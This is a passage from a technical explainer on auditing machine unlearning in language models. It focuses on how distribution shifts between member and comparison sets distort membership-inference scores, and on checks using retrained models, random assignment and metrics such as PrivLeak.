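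A blind score near 0.5 is reassuring, but the two sets may differ more than it shows. Meeus and colleagues stress that a more advanced classifier might find subtler differences than theirs did, and LAION-MI had passed its curators' own test. The auditor should therefore try several techniques, including a search for rare strings, and report only that these classifiers found no difference.

The result also applies only to the exact sets tested, so the auditor has to repeat the blind test after every change to the comparison set. The Pile's random split passed the bag-of-words test, but its members and non-members share many passages. Other researchers removed every non-member that shared more than 20% of its seven-word runs with the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that this raised the blind AUC from 0.50 to 0.73 on arXiv papers and from 0.51 to 0.86 on computer code.

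Even an ideal blind test could miss a difference in how models score the two sets. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an invented example, adapted here to the forum. Suppose that, without her post in the training data, half of all training runs produce a model with a loss of 0 on it and the other half a model with a loss of 1, while every comparison post has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 then has no false positives among the comparison posts, but it would wrongly flag her post on half of all retrained models. The posts could look the same to a blind classifier, so the auditor would discover the problem only by retraining.

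### When an attack only has to beat the blind score

If the sets differ and can't be replaced, one option is to accept the shift and require only that the membership attack do better than the blind classifier. Das and colleagues recommend comparing attacks with strong blind baselines wherever differences might remain, and *PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) builds a privacy audit around this comparison. It uses artificial records from a generative model as non-members, then compares a classifier given each record and the audited model's loss on it with another given only the record. If the second classifier does as well as any classifier could from the record alone, any improvement over it must come from the audited model.

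In practice, that condition is hard to meet. A language model has been trained on far more text than a word-counting classifier, so it may be better at recognising a difference in style. On 32-token texts from the VL-MIA-Text benchmark, Emelyanov and colleagues compare a published attack's AUC of 0.962 with 0.849 for their own blind classifier. On 64-token texts, the figures were 0.993 and 0.955. The gap was two thirds smaller, so at least part of the attack's lead on the shorter texts may have arisen because the blind classifier could learn little from 32 tokens. Kazmi and colleagues strengthen their blind classifier by giving it the loss of a helper model trained on artificial records. They warn that a better baseline could still reduce their leakage estimate, so it is not a guaranteed minimum.

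Subtracting the blind score also adds its uncertainty to the result. Braun tested whether a language model's internal activations separate benchmark questions from reference questions by more than their wording does. One audit gave a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence. But the correction for wording was an estimate that changed with the random split of the data. When Braun included that variation, the p-value rose to 0.0745, so the result was no longer significant at the usual 0.05 level.

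The rule breaks down completely when the blind score is close to 1, because no score can be much higher. Suppose, in the normal model, that a memory signal of m = 0.5 is independent of everything the blind classifier uses, and that an attacker combines the two optimally. The first row below shows a perfectly matched comparison, and the other rows use the blind scores that Meeus and colleagues measured on arXiv papers, the trimmed Gutenberg books and the complete Gutenberg books.

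| Blind AUC | Best AUC with the memory signal added | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| 0.690 | 0.729 | 0.039 |
| 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.009 |
| 0.997 | 0.9972 | 0.0002 |

The model's memorisation is the same in every row, but in the last row no audit of realistic size could detect it. An attack that uses only the loss does even worse, because its AUC of 0.638 is below every blind score except the first. Meeus and colleagues warn that an auditor could then wrongly conclude that the model hasn't memorised anything.

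Kazmi and colleagues' results show the same pattern. They report leakage as a privacy loss, where zero means the audit detected none. For an image classifier trained for 20 passes over its data, their method gave 0.33, close to the 0.42 that the same kind of attack found with real held-out images. For a small language model trained for 37 passes, it gave 0.22, while real held-out text gave 1.04 and another established audit gave 2.82. About 97% of the blind classifier's most confident guesses were right on text, compared with about 92% on images.

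For unlearning, this failure favours whoever wants the deletion to pass. If the forum approved a method whenever the attack failed to beat the blind score, it could approve almost any method by choosing comparison posts that differ enough from the deleted ones.

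## Check whether the sets differ in date

Text written after a model was trained is the easiest to confirm as unseen, and for a large language model it is often the only unseen text an outsider can get. Retraining such a model to test a membership attack costs too much, and many developers publish neither their training documents nor a randomly held-out test set. An outsider can still guess that a model was trained on Wikipedia, and can be fairly sure that its training data contains no articles written after its cutoff, the date when collection of that data ended. Researchers therefore took members from before the cutoff and non-members from after it. These are post-hoc comparison sets, because the researchers gathered the non-members after training.

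Meeus and colleagues trace the practice to two groups that developed it in parallel in 2023, one of which included several of them. The first results looked strong. One group reported an AUC of 0.74 on Wikipedia text for Meta's LLaMA-30B and 0.88 on books for OpenAI's GPT-3. The other reported 0.86 on books and 0.68 on academic papers for OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's model. By September 2024, other researchers had tested at least ten new attacks on these or similar datasets.

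### WikiMIA, BookMIA and their successors

Weijia Shi and colleagues built the datasets that became standard, including WikiMIA. Its members come from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and its non-members from pages about events from 2023 onwards, so the same dataset works for any model trained in between. But a page about an event nearly always gives the event's date. Das and colleagues trained a blind word-count classifier on WikiMIA, and it identified 94.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack.

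BookMIA consists of 512-token excerpts from books. The non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later, and the members from books that GPT-3 was already known to have memorised. Apart from the problem of date, almost any attack will score well on members chosen because a model had memorised them, so its score is a poor guide to how it would perform on an ordinary forget set.

Meeus and colleagues ran their own word-count classifier on these datasets and on later ones, and listed some of the words that contributed most to its decisions.

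| Dataset | Non-members | Blind AUC | Telltale words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia event pages from 2023 onwards | 0.99 | 2014, 2022, 2023 |
| BookMIA | Books first published in 2023 or later | 0.94 | didn, wasn, hadn, upon |
| ArXiv | Full papers from after OpenLLaMA's cutoff | 0.69 | 2007, 2010, prove, mathcal |
| ArXivMIA | Abstracts of papers from after early 2024 | 0.60 | training, github, mathbb |
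| StackMIA | Stack Exchange posts from after early 2023 | 0.61 | magnetic, people, surface |

The years in the WikiMIA row are the dates of the events, and those in the ArXiv row come from citations. "Didn" and "wasn" are left over when a program splits "didn't" and "wasn't" at the apostrophe. Meeus and colleagues attribute these fragments to a change in formatting between the older and newer books.

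ArXivMIA is more instructive for an auditor because abstracts rarely contain a year, yet the classifier still did better than chance because research topics had changed. StackMIA's telltale words don't look like signs of date. The blind AUCs of 0.60 and 0.61 are well below WikiMIA's, but they are still large next to the effect that auditors hope to measure. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested attacks on random splits of training data and found none with an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code.

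### Moving the dates while the members stay the same

A high blind AUC doesn't prove that a membership score responds to the same difference. Duan and colleagues, who first raised the problem, tested this. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, because the Pile's training and test documents are both public. Their members were Wikipedia articles from the Pile, whose copy of Wikipedia dates from before March 2020. They compared these first with the Pile's held-out articles, and then with Wikipedia articles created between August 2023 and January 2024.

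With the newer articles as non-members, the AUC of the loss attack on the largest model rose from 0.52 to 0.68. The AUC of a reference-based attack, which subtracts a second model's loss from the audited model's, rose from 0.58 to 0.80. The audited model and the source of the members stayed the same, so the increase came from the choice of non-members.

Duan and colleagues suggest that the second model caused the larger increase. Subtracting its loss is supposed to correct for how hard a text is to predict, but its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, so it probably predicted recent material better than Pythia did. If so, the subtraction left the new articles with conspicuously high scores, which marked them as non-members. An auditor who corrects for difficulty with a newer model may therefore increase the effect of a temporal shift.

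The shift also distorts comparisons between models. With the newer articles, the reference-based attack's AUC was 0.60 on the smallest Pythia model tested and 0.80 on the largest. With the held-out articles, it rose only from 0.52 to 0.58. Much of the first increase seems to come from how the larger models respond to the difference in date, but someone who saw only the first pair of numbers could easily conclude that large models memorise far more than small ones.

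In a finer test, Duan and colleagues kept a set of arXiv papers posted before July 2020 as members and drew non-members from seven later months. The AUC generally rose as the non-members became more recent, from 0.72 for August 2020 to 0.80 for June 2023. One would expect this pattern if the attack were partly detecting the papers' age.

The AUC for August 2020 was 0.72, even though those papers appeared only shortly after the last members. With a random split of arXiv papers, the best attack on the same model had reached only 0.58. One likely reason for the gap is that the members came from all the earlier years and the non-members from a single month, so the typical member was much older than the typical non-member. Differences in collection may also have contributed, since Duan and colleagues downloaded the newer papers by a slightly different route from the one used for the Pile.

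They also measured text overlap. On average, 39.3% of the seven-word runs in the randomly held-out papers also occurred in the training data, compared with 22.7% for papers from August 2020 and 20.5% for papers from June 2023. The newer papers share fewer phrases with the training data, which makes them harder to predict. But the overlap hardly changed between the two later dates while the AUC kept rising, so it can't be the whole explanation. Duan and colleagues suspect that changes in topic also contribute, as do details that reveal a paper's age, such as dates, references and new terms.

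### False positives at the wrong date

A temporal shift especially distorts the TPR at 1% FPR, because the auditor uses the comparison set to choose the threshold. Duan and colleagues set a threshold that only 1% of the newer Wikipedia articles passed, then applied it to held-out articles from the same period as the members. Between 7.5% and 10.3% of those articles passed, depending on the attack, although Pythia had been trained on none of them. When they set the threshold for a 5% false-positive rate, between 18% and 24% passed.

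Suppose the forum sets its threshold using posts written after the fine-tuning run and finds that 10% of the deleted posts exceed it. The forum would appear to have ten times as many exposed posts as expected by chance. But a model retrained without the deleted posts might give the same result, because 10% of posts from the same years that the model never trained on could also exceed that threshold.

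### Two sets that were both unseen

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, kept the difference in date between the two sets but removed the difference in membership. They first ran Min-K% Prob, an attack that averages only the lowest token log-probabilities, on WikiMIA with a Pythia model, and the AUC was close to 0.7. They then kept the newer articles but replaced the older ones with Wikipedia articles from the Pile's validation set, which its curators had held out from training and checked for duplicates of the training data. Pythia had not been trained on either of the resulting sets, so an attack that detected only membership would have had an AUC of 0.5.

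The AUC was again about 0.7. In the normal model of scores used above, m is zero here by construction, so the result comes entirely from the shift d, which is about 0.74. When Maini and colleagues instead compared training articles with validation articles from the same period, the AUC was close to 0.5.

The match between the two AUCs of 0.7 is only approximate, since Maini and colleagues also saw the attack's AUC vary between 0.4 and 0.7 across random subsets of the Pile. Together with the results of Duan and colleagues, though, it is strong evidence that dates alone can produce AUCs as high as those researchers had been reporting as evidence of memorisation. It is less certain that dates account for all of the original results. Duan and colleagues could not reconstruct the earlier experiments, partly because Meta has not released LLaMA's training data.

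### An unlearning study with newer comparison texts

Meeus and colleagues warn that the flawed design had spread from research on attacks to research on defences, and they cite one study of unlearning, *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* (Yao, Chien and colleagues, 2024). They don't examine its findings, but the study's design shows which findings are in doubt.

Yao and colleagues tested unlearning on data from a model's main training run. Few outsiders can obtain such data, but the developers of Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, gave them a sample. The researchers randomly drew forget sets of academic papers, code and books from this sample, applied seven unlearning methods, and measured the AUC of Min-K% Prob before and after. Their non-members were newer texts of the same three kinds, with the books taken from BookMIA's non-members.

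| Forget set | Comparison set | Perplexity of each before unlearning | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 arXiv papers | Papers from August 2023 | 3.65 and 3.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
| 2,000 GitHub files | Files from November 2023 | 2.40 and 3.42 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| 100 books | 50 recent books | 7.62 and 10.11 | 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.70 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a lower value means the model predicts the text better. Yao and colleagues also used the newer texts as a substitute for retraining. They assumed that a retrained model would have about the same perplexity on the forget set as the original model had on the newer texts, and adjusted each method's learning rate to bring the unlearned model's perplexity on the forget set close to that value.

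Under this assumption, the comparison set determines when unlearning is complete. For a score based on perplexity, matching the two sets' scores means setting d + m to zero, which leaves m = −d. That is correct only if there is no shift. If code from November 2023 is harder to predict than older code for reasons unrelated to training, the target of 3.42 is too high and the methods overshoot. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap between 2.40 and 3.42 to the model's weaker generalisation on code, but the data are not enough to distinguish that explanation from a difference in date or in the kinds of repository sampled.

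An overshoot would also affect the study's results on side effects. The original model solved 16.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of programming ability, but only 2.4% after unlearning the GitHub files with one of the methods. Yao and colleagues conclude that it is hard to unlearn code while preserving the ability to write it. They may be right, but some of the damage could have come from unlearning past the point that retraining would have reached.

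The initial AUCs for code and books could reflect memory, distribution shift or both. The final AUCs for code don't necessarily show a failure to forget, because a retrained model might also have an AUC well above 0.5 against the newer files. The drops in AUC suggest that the methods changed something, but they don't show how much memory remained.

Even the ranking of methods is unreliable. On books, the method with the lowest AUC, 0.56, appears to be the best because Yao and colleagues treat values near 0.5 as better unlearning. But if a retrained model would have had an AUC of 0.64, the best match would be a different method that scored 0.64, which the study's criterion ranks near the bottom.

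The difference in date distorts the arXiv result less, because the original model predicted the old and new papers almost equally well. However, Yao and colleagues interpret the small fall in AUC as a reduction in privacy leakage, even though the attack was already near chance before unlearning and so had detected hardly any leakage to reduce. This does not affect their estimate that unlearning needs about 100,000 times less computation than retraining, because they calculated it from the number of tokens and the size of the model.

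Yao and colleagues mention that a model's developer could take the comparison texts from its own test set. This would solve the problem of differing dates if the developer had set those texts aside at random before training.

### Newer benchmarks

Researchers kept using the old datasets after these criticisms appeared. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested an attack on datasets including WikiMIA and BookMIA. The attack needs only the text a model generates, so it can be used on closed models such as GPT-4. They acknowledge WikiMIA's temporal shift but explain that few other benchmarks work for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose its training data.

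Hallinan and colleagues also used WikiMIA-24, which another group had published in 2025. Its members are still Wikipedia articles written before 2017, but its non-members are articles written after 1 March 2024. This updates the dataset for newer models but widens the date gap between members and non-members. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that it probably has the same weakness as the original.

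Their own dataset, WikiMIA-2024 Hard, is a more serious attempt at repair. It pairs two versions of a Wikipedia article's summary, so both texts cover the same subject. The member is from the end of 2016, and the non-member is from 2024 or later. The two versions differ in length by no more than 20%, and by at least a minimum number of edits so that they aren't near-copies.

Comparing earlier and later versions of the same Wikipedia summary removes most of the difference in topic but not the difference in date. Editors revise a summary because something has happened, so the later version is more likely to mention a recent year, a death or a new office-holder. A blind test on the exact pairs would show how much this matters. The design also makes it less clear which text was in the training data. A later version may keep sentences the model was trained on, and if the model was trained on a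 2020 copy of Wikipedia, the wording in that copy may match neither version.

OLMo-Detect, the 2026 benchmark discussed above, also matches the dates, which is possible because the training data of the OLMo models is public.

### A check on dates

The forum has an advantage over these researchers because it knows when each post went online. It should still compare the whole distribution of dates in the two sets, and not just the earliest and latest. Matching one kind of date may not be enough, as the Gutenberg books showed. The auditor can look for the remaining signs of date in the posts themselves:

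1. Extract every year mentioned in each post and compare the latest ones across the two sets.
2. Do the same for anything a post refers to, such as cited works, software versions and links. Das and colleagues labelled an arXiv paper a member if it cited only work from before 2022. This rule caught 10.6% of members without a single false positive, while the best attack caught 5.9% at an FPR of 1%.
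3. Compare the openings and endings of posts separately from the middles, since signatures, quoted replies and licence notices tend to follow a template. Look at punctuation and contractions too.
4. Rank words by how much more often they occur in one set than in the other. Das and colleagues found that arXiv papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a command from a conference template. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March, and the conference's deadline was 8 March.

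Deleting the years from the posts would hide the first sign of the date shift but would not remove the shift, as ArXivMIA's abstracts show. Sets separated by a short gap can still differ, since the vocabulary of arXiv papers changed in just one month.

The forum can then adapt Duan and colleagues' experiment to check whether dates affect its own audit. It divides the comparison posts by month and calculates the membership AUC for each month against the same forget set. How well the model memorized the deleted posts doesn't depend on the dates of the comparison posts, so an AUC that rises steadily as those dates get further from the forget set's points to a temporal shift. A flat AUC is less informative because a one-time change could also produce it. If the forum changed its quoting format just after the fine-tuning run, for example, every later month would differ from the forget set by the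 same amount.

The design that Maini and colleagues used can expose such a constant gap. It requires some posts from the same years as the forget set that the forum never used in training, perhaps because a technical fault left them out. The auditor tests whether the membership attack can distinguish these posts from the newer comparison posts. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 can't come from memorization, because the model was trained on neither group. If the forum finds enough of these older posts, and they were left out for reasons unrelated to their content, it should use them as the comparison set instead of the newer ones.

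## Run the test on a model retrained without the data

An auditor can match the datasets on dates or other attributes and still miss the one causing the shift. Testing a model retrained without the forget set is a more general check because it can detect a shift whatever its cause. This model never trained on the forget set, so m is zero in the normal model and the AUC depends only on d. A valid membership test should therefore give an AUC near 0.5 on the retrained model.

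Gulati and Wunder retrain a few times to check the test itself, and only then use it to judge methods that need less compute. They accept that a forum with a retrained model could simply deploy that model, but their approach requires retraining only to set up the audit, not for every deletion request.

### Two collections and two small models

Gulati and Wunder applied this check to ArxivMIA's abstracts and BookMIA's book excerpts, using two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both collections label a record 1 if the base model's pretraining data probably included it and 0 if not. For each of three random seeds, they drew 1,000 records with label 1 and split them into a forget set of 200 and a retain set of 800. They fine-tuned one model on all 1,000 records and another, the retrained model, on only the retain set. The comparison set was 300 records with label 0, which neither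 model was fine-tuned on.

They accept a comparison set only if the retrained model's AUC, averaged over the seeds, is between 0.45 and 0.55. They fixed this band before their confirmatory runs and call it an engineering tolerance, not a statistical test. The last column below shows each AUC converted to d. A positive d means the shift makes the forget records look trained on, which lowers the AUC on their scale.

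| Comparison | Model | Retrained model's AUC | Implied d |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, label 0 | Llama | 0.474 | 0.09 |
| ArxivMIA, label 0 | Qwen | 0.473 | 0.10 |
| BookMIA, label 0 | Llama | 0.122 | 1.65 |
| BookMIA, label 0 | Qwen | 0.257 | 0.92 |
| BookMIA, unused label 1 | Qwen | 0.523 | −0.08 |

ArxivMIA passes with both models. BookMIA fails with both, so an auditor who used it in the usual way would have rejected a perfect deletion.

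In the last row, Gulati and Wunder corrected the comparison by replacing the comparison set with 300 label-1 excerpts that neither run had used. They kept the same Qwen models and forget sets, and the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. BookMIA's labels concern pretraining, whereas the audit concerned fine-tuning, so the original label-0 excerpts differed from the forget excerpts in the kind of book they came from as well as in whether the original model had been fine-tuned on them. The replacement excerpts differed only in whether the model had been fine-tuned on them.

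ArxivMIA passed the retraining check even though the word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues had distinguished its two groups with an AUC of 0.60. The difference in research topics evidently had little effect on this membership score. A comparison set can therefore fail a blind test and still be usable, but passing the retraining check supports using it only with the same score, performance measure, model and kind of forget set.

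### Why the base model gave no warning

Running this check on the base model requires no retraining, but it did not reveal that one collection was unusable. BookMIA's AUC there was about 0.46, which is within the band and almost equal to ArxivMIA's 0.463.

Gulati and Wunder's loss ratio could not have revealed a problem at that stage, because on the base model it equals 1 for every record, which makes the AUC exactly 0.5. The figures near 0.46 must come from a different score, presumably the plain loss.

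Gulati and Wunder report that the mismatch begins to matter after fine-tuning on the retain set, but they don't isolate the mechanism. Judging from their design, the most likely explanation is the same as in the beekeeping example. The retained excerpts came from the same pool as the forget excerpts, so fine-tuning on them would have lowered the loss on the forget excerpts by a larger proportion than the loss on the newer, label-0 books. The loss on unused label-1 excerpts would have fallen by about the same proportion as the loss on the forget excerpts, which fits the AUC of 0.523 after the repair.

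### An AUC of 0.501 from a collapsed model

Even with a valid comparison set, an AUC near 0.5 can be misleading. On the repaired BookMIA comparison, Gulati and Wunder tested a method that alternates gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. At an aggressive setting, its AUC was 0.501, closer to chance than the retrained model's 0.523. But two of the three models had collapsed, and all three failed the test of how well they still predicted other text. A model that can no longer predict anything provides little basis for ranking forget records above comparison records.

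Gulati and Wunder therefore add a criterion that they call the targeted shift fraction, or TSF. It measures how far unlearning moved the loss, in units of how far exact retraining moved it on the forget set:

TSF(P) = [L(unlearned; P) − L(original; P)] / [L(retrained; F) − L(original; F)]

Here L is the average loss per token, F is the forget set, and P is either the forget set or the retain set. A method passes if its TSF is at least 0.50 on the forget set and between −0.20 and 0.20 on the retain set.

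If the former user's three posts are equally long, their average loss is 0.53 on the original model and 1.90 on the retrained model, a rise of 1.37. The unlearned model's average loss on these posts must be at least 0.68 higher than the original model's, and its average loss on the retained posts may change by no more than 0.27. The forget-set condition sets no upper limit on the rise, so detecting an overshoot depends on the membership band.

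The utility criterion limits the increase in perplexity:

exp(L(unlearned; P) − L(original; P)) ≤ 1.10

This must hold for the retain set and for held-out text. It allows the average loss to rise by about 0.095, a much tighter limit on damage to the forum's retained posts than the 0.27 above.

A single saved model must meet all these criteria, and its training must not have produced infinite or absurdly large losses. A setting passes only if the models from all three seeds pass, because an average can meet the thresholds when individual models don't. At one strength of the gradient-ascent method, the averages over three seeds met both the targeted-shift and utility thresholds, but only one of the three models met both, and none had an AUC within the band.

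Gulati and Wunder also ran controls to measure how much the loss changes when nothing is deleted. They repeated the original fine-tuning on the same data with different random choices. The TSF on the forget set was 0.001 for ArxivMIA and −0.008 for BookMIA, so chance in training explains almost none of the difference between the original and retrained models. They then gave the original model a routine update on 200 new records, which raised the TSF to 0.132 on ArxivMIA and 0.063 on BookMIA, although every forget record had been in the training data. The same update lowered the retrained model's TSF from 1 to 0.911 on ArxivMIA and 0.947 on BookMIA. A small rise in loss on the forget set is therefore not evidence of deletion, and a developer who keeps updating a model needs to give the reference model the same updates.

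On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained models passed every criterion on all three seeds, so the criteria can be met, but no tested configuration of any approximate method did the same. Besides the gradient-ascent method, Gulati and Wunder tried negative preference optimisation, which penalises the model for assigning high probability to forget records, and SCRUB, which trains a copy to imitate the original model on retained records and diverge from it on forget records. Weak settings of the gradient-ascent method changed the loss on the forget set too little, and strong ones damaged the rest of the model.

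A membership test alone would have led to a different conclusion. At four of the seven gradient-ascent strengths, the average AUC was within the band. But perplexity on the retained abstracts rose at all four, by a factor of about 13 in the mildest case and 49 million in the worst.

### How far these experiments reach

Gulati and Wunder devised the repair after seeing the failure, and ran it only for BookMIA with Qwen. The result strongly suggests that the choice of comparison records caused that failure, but it doesn't establish the cause for Llama or show that every membership test on BookMIA fails. Their models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and they fine-tuned them by freezing the base model and training small, low-rank additions to it. Larger models, or models whose parameters are all trained, may behave differently.

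The retrained model also trained for fewer steps than the original, 150 compared with 186, because its dataset was smaller. Part of the difference between their losses may therefore come from the shorter training rather than the missing records. TSF uses the full difference as the unit for all its other measurements.

The base models' pretraining data probably included the label-1 records, so even the retrained model may have been exposed to them. That model is a correct reference for deleting the records from the fine-tuning stage, which is all that Gulati and Wunder claim.

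The band of 0.45 to 0.55 is fairly loose. The retrained and unlearned models can both pass with AUCs at opposite edges, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations assuming normally distributed scores. That is about as much memory as the loss attack detected in Even and colleagues' matched experiment with White House titles, where nobody had unlearned anything. An auditor can tighten the test by also comparing the two AUCs with each other.

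### PrivLeak and the choice of denominator

The MUSE benchmark compares the two AUCs directly. Lee and colleagues define its leakage metric as

PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

Because a low AUC here means that the forget records look like training data, a negative PrivLeak indicates remaining memory and a positive one indicates an overshoot. Lee and colleagues count values from −5% to 5% as success. In a footnote to this formula, they concede that a distribution shift may move the retrained model's AUC away from 0.5.

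*DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for forget sets that share knowledge with the retain set, gives a reason to expect such a shift. A retrained model still learns the shared knowledge from the retain set, while the comparison set contains only unseen content. The forget and comparison sets are therefore not expected to match even after ideal unlearning, and *DUSK* also measures the AUC relative to the retrained model's.

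Subtracting the retrained model's AUC makes sense, but dividing by it creates a new problem. In the table below, the unlearned model's AUC is 0.10 below the retrained model's in both rows. The retrained model's AUC in the second row is close to the one Gulati and Wunder found for Qwen on BookMIA.

| Retrained AUC | Unlearned AUC | PrivLeak | PrivLeak with the AUC's direction reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
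| 0.50 | 0.40 | −20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | −40% | 13% |

The same gap of 0.10 gives 20% leakage with a matched comparison set and 40% with a mismatched one. Some increase is reasonable, because AUC differences shrink under a strong shift. But PrivLeak doubles, while the remaining memory in the normal model rises by only about 40%, from 0.36 standard deviations in the first row to 0.51 in the second. Reversing the direction of the AUC changes nothing about the model or its memory, yet it lowers the second row's leakage from 40% to 13%, below the first row's. Publishing both AUCs alongside PrivLeak would let readers see whether a large value is due to the denominator.

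PrivLeak's denominator, the retrained model's AUC, is a problem for at most one of MUSE's two collections. The News collection consists of BBC articles that all date from after August 2023, and they were split at random. The retrained model's AUC on News was 0.47, which gives little sign of a shift. Even so, an unlearned model with an AUC of exactly 0.50 would have a PrivLeak of 6.4% and narrowly fail.

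For Books, the forget set is 1.1 million tokens of the Harry Potter novels, and the comparison set is another 0.6 million tokens of Harry Potter text. The retain set comes from a fan wiki. Lee and colleagues don't explain how they divided the novels, and they give no AUC for the retrained model. However, one method had a PrivLeak of 56.5%, which implies that the retrained model's AUC is at most 1/1.565, or about 0.64, since no AUC can exceed 1.

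Gradient ascent ruined the Books model as thoroughly as the News model. On News, its PrivLeak of 5.2% corresponds to an AUC of 0.49, which is close to chance. If its AUC on Books was also near chance, its PrivLeak of −25% there would imply an AUC of about 0.67 for the retrained model, slightly above the maximum. A retrained AUC around 0.6 is therefore plausible, which would mean that the comparison text is easier to predict than the forget text. But a collapsed model's AUC needn't be near chance, so only the missing AUC could confirm this.

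The same News result shows that PrivLeak, like the plain AUC, can give a useless model a good score. Lee and colleagues write in their abstract that only one of the eight methods avoids severe privacy leakage. Judging by the News results, that method is gradient ascent, which left a useless model. Gulati and Wunder's collapsed model would score even better. With an AUC of 0.501 against a reference of 0.523, its PrivLeak would be −4.2%, which counts as success.

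### Rankings that use PrivLeak

Researchers still compare methods by PrivLeak. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) repeats the caveat about distribution shifts and then uses the metric. In *EvoMU* (2026), Batorski and Swoboda used a language model to search for better unlearning objectives and reported PrivLeak on both MUSE collections. On Books, their method had a PrivLeak of −27.3% and scored 53.6 on retained knowledge. Gradient ascent had a slightly better PrivLeak, −24.1%, even though it scored zero on retained knowledge.

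*GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) combines PrivLeak with other measures into a single score. The paper presents a method that edits a model's weights in one step, and ranks this method against others by the average of retained knowledge and forgetting. The published numbers fit a formula in which PrivLeak makes up a third of the forgetting part. On News, gradient ascent gets a final score of 46.6 with zero retained knowledge, while negative preference optimisation gets 40.7 with retained knowledge of 37.6. Without PrivLeak, the scores would be 50.0 and 53.9, reversing their order.

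Batorski and colleagues also report that storing the retrained model's parameters at 4-bit precision moves its PrivLeak from zero to −2.1% on News and −3.6% on Books. The change on Books is equal to most of the 5% tolerance, even though the training data is the same. If a developer intends to deploy a compressed model, the reference should be a retrained model with the same compression.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports PrivLeak as a diagnostic rather than a primary measure, on the grounds that such metrics need a reference model and are hard to interpret when a model collapses. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (November 2026) still reports leakage on MUSE, and attributes a large loss of retained knowledge on that benchmark to overlap in names, phrasing and themes between the forget and retain sets. Such overlap could also help a retrained model predict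 the forget set, which is the kind of shift *DUSK* describes.

### When full retraining is impossible

Few auditors can repeat the main training run of a large model, but if the forget records entered only during fine-tuning, they need to repeat only that stage. Lee and colleagues did this, choosing base models that had not seen the relevant texts. For News they used LLaMA-2 7B, which Meta had released before the BBC published the articles. For Books they used a model whose developers had left the Harry Potter novels out of its pretraining data.

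Repeating this stage can even take less compute than the unlearning method it is meant to check. In *Does Unlearning Survive Collaboration?* (2026), retraining on 3,000 retained question-and-answer pairs took 14.7 GPU-hours per run, compared with 18.0 for the paper's own unlearning method. A developer in that position could simply deploy the retrained model instead of the unlearned one.

The forum can also repeat its fine-tuning without the former user's posts, but those posts are probably public, and the base model may have been pretrained on a copy of them. If so, the retrained model would show what correct deletion from the fine-tuning stage looks like, but it could not support a claim that the model had never learned from them.

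If the records were part of the main training run, the developer can train smaller models with and without a sample forget set and check the comparison set on those. The sample should resemble real deletion requests. A check on randomly chosen posts is weak evidence about a request to delete everything one person wrote, so the forum should remove every post by each user it samples.

If a small retrained model fails the test, that is a good reason to replace the comparison set. A pass is weaker evidence, because the effect of a shift can grow with the model, as it seems to have done in Duan and colleagues' test with newer Wikipedia articles. Training at two or three sizes would show whether the retrained model's AUC moves away from 0.5 as the models grow. But the auditor shouldn't subtract a small model's shift from a large model's score, because the shift can differ even between models of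 similar size. The same BookMIA comparison gave implied shifts of 1.65 and 0.92 for Gulati and Wunder's two models, which are close in size.

Sometimes an auditor can do none of this, for example when testing a closed model from outside. Gulati and Wunder concede that an audit without even a representative set of retraining runs cannot provide the same level of evidence. When a comparison set fails their check, they allow the auditor to report an unlearned model's AUC as a diagnostic but not to use it to judge the method. An auditor who cannot run the check can likewise report the AUC, but should give no verdict on the deletion, because the AUC that a correct deletion would have produced is unknown.

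## Assign records at random before training

An auditor who can't retrain the model can't measure d, the shift between the two sets, but a developer can keep it close to zero by drawing the sets at random before training. Suppose the forum had drawn 1,000 posts to train on and later delete, and another 1,000 to leave out. Each post would have been equally likely to land in either set, so the sets wouldn't differ systematically in date, topic or even properties that nobody thought to record.

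A single random assignment can still produce uneven sets by chance. In the normal model, with 1,000 independent records in each set, a retrained model's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.013. Larger sets reduce this error but not a systematic shift.

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* reports a case in which random assignment worked well. The forget set was a random 1% of the training data in Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small labelled images. Two attacks had AUCs of 0.493 and 0.498 on the retrained model, so there was no visible shift. On the original model, their AUCs were 0.816 and 0.847, so they could detect the memory that unlearning was supposed to remove.

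### From the pool to the stored assignment

The forum would proceed in this order:

1. Define the pool, for example every public post from 2019 to 2024, and decide which posts are eligible for training.
2. Clean the whole pool. Every filter for quality, length, language and duplicates comes before the draw, so it can't treat the sets differently.
3. Draw the forget, retain and comparison sets from the cleaned pool with a random number generator.
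4. Store the assignment with the random seed and the version of each filter, and keep the comparison set out of all later training, including routine updates.

Random assignment produces a fair test of an unlearning method on randomly chosen records. Real deletion requests aren't random, but random assignment can still help test them. Suppose a forum trains a model on its users' posts but leaves out a random tenth of the users. Some of the people who later request deletion will belong to that tenth, and their posts can serve as the comparison set for requests from the other users. Everyone in both groups asked for deletion, so only the random assignment determined whose posts the forum trained on.

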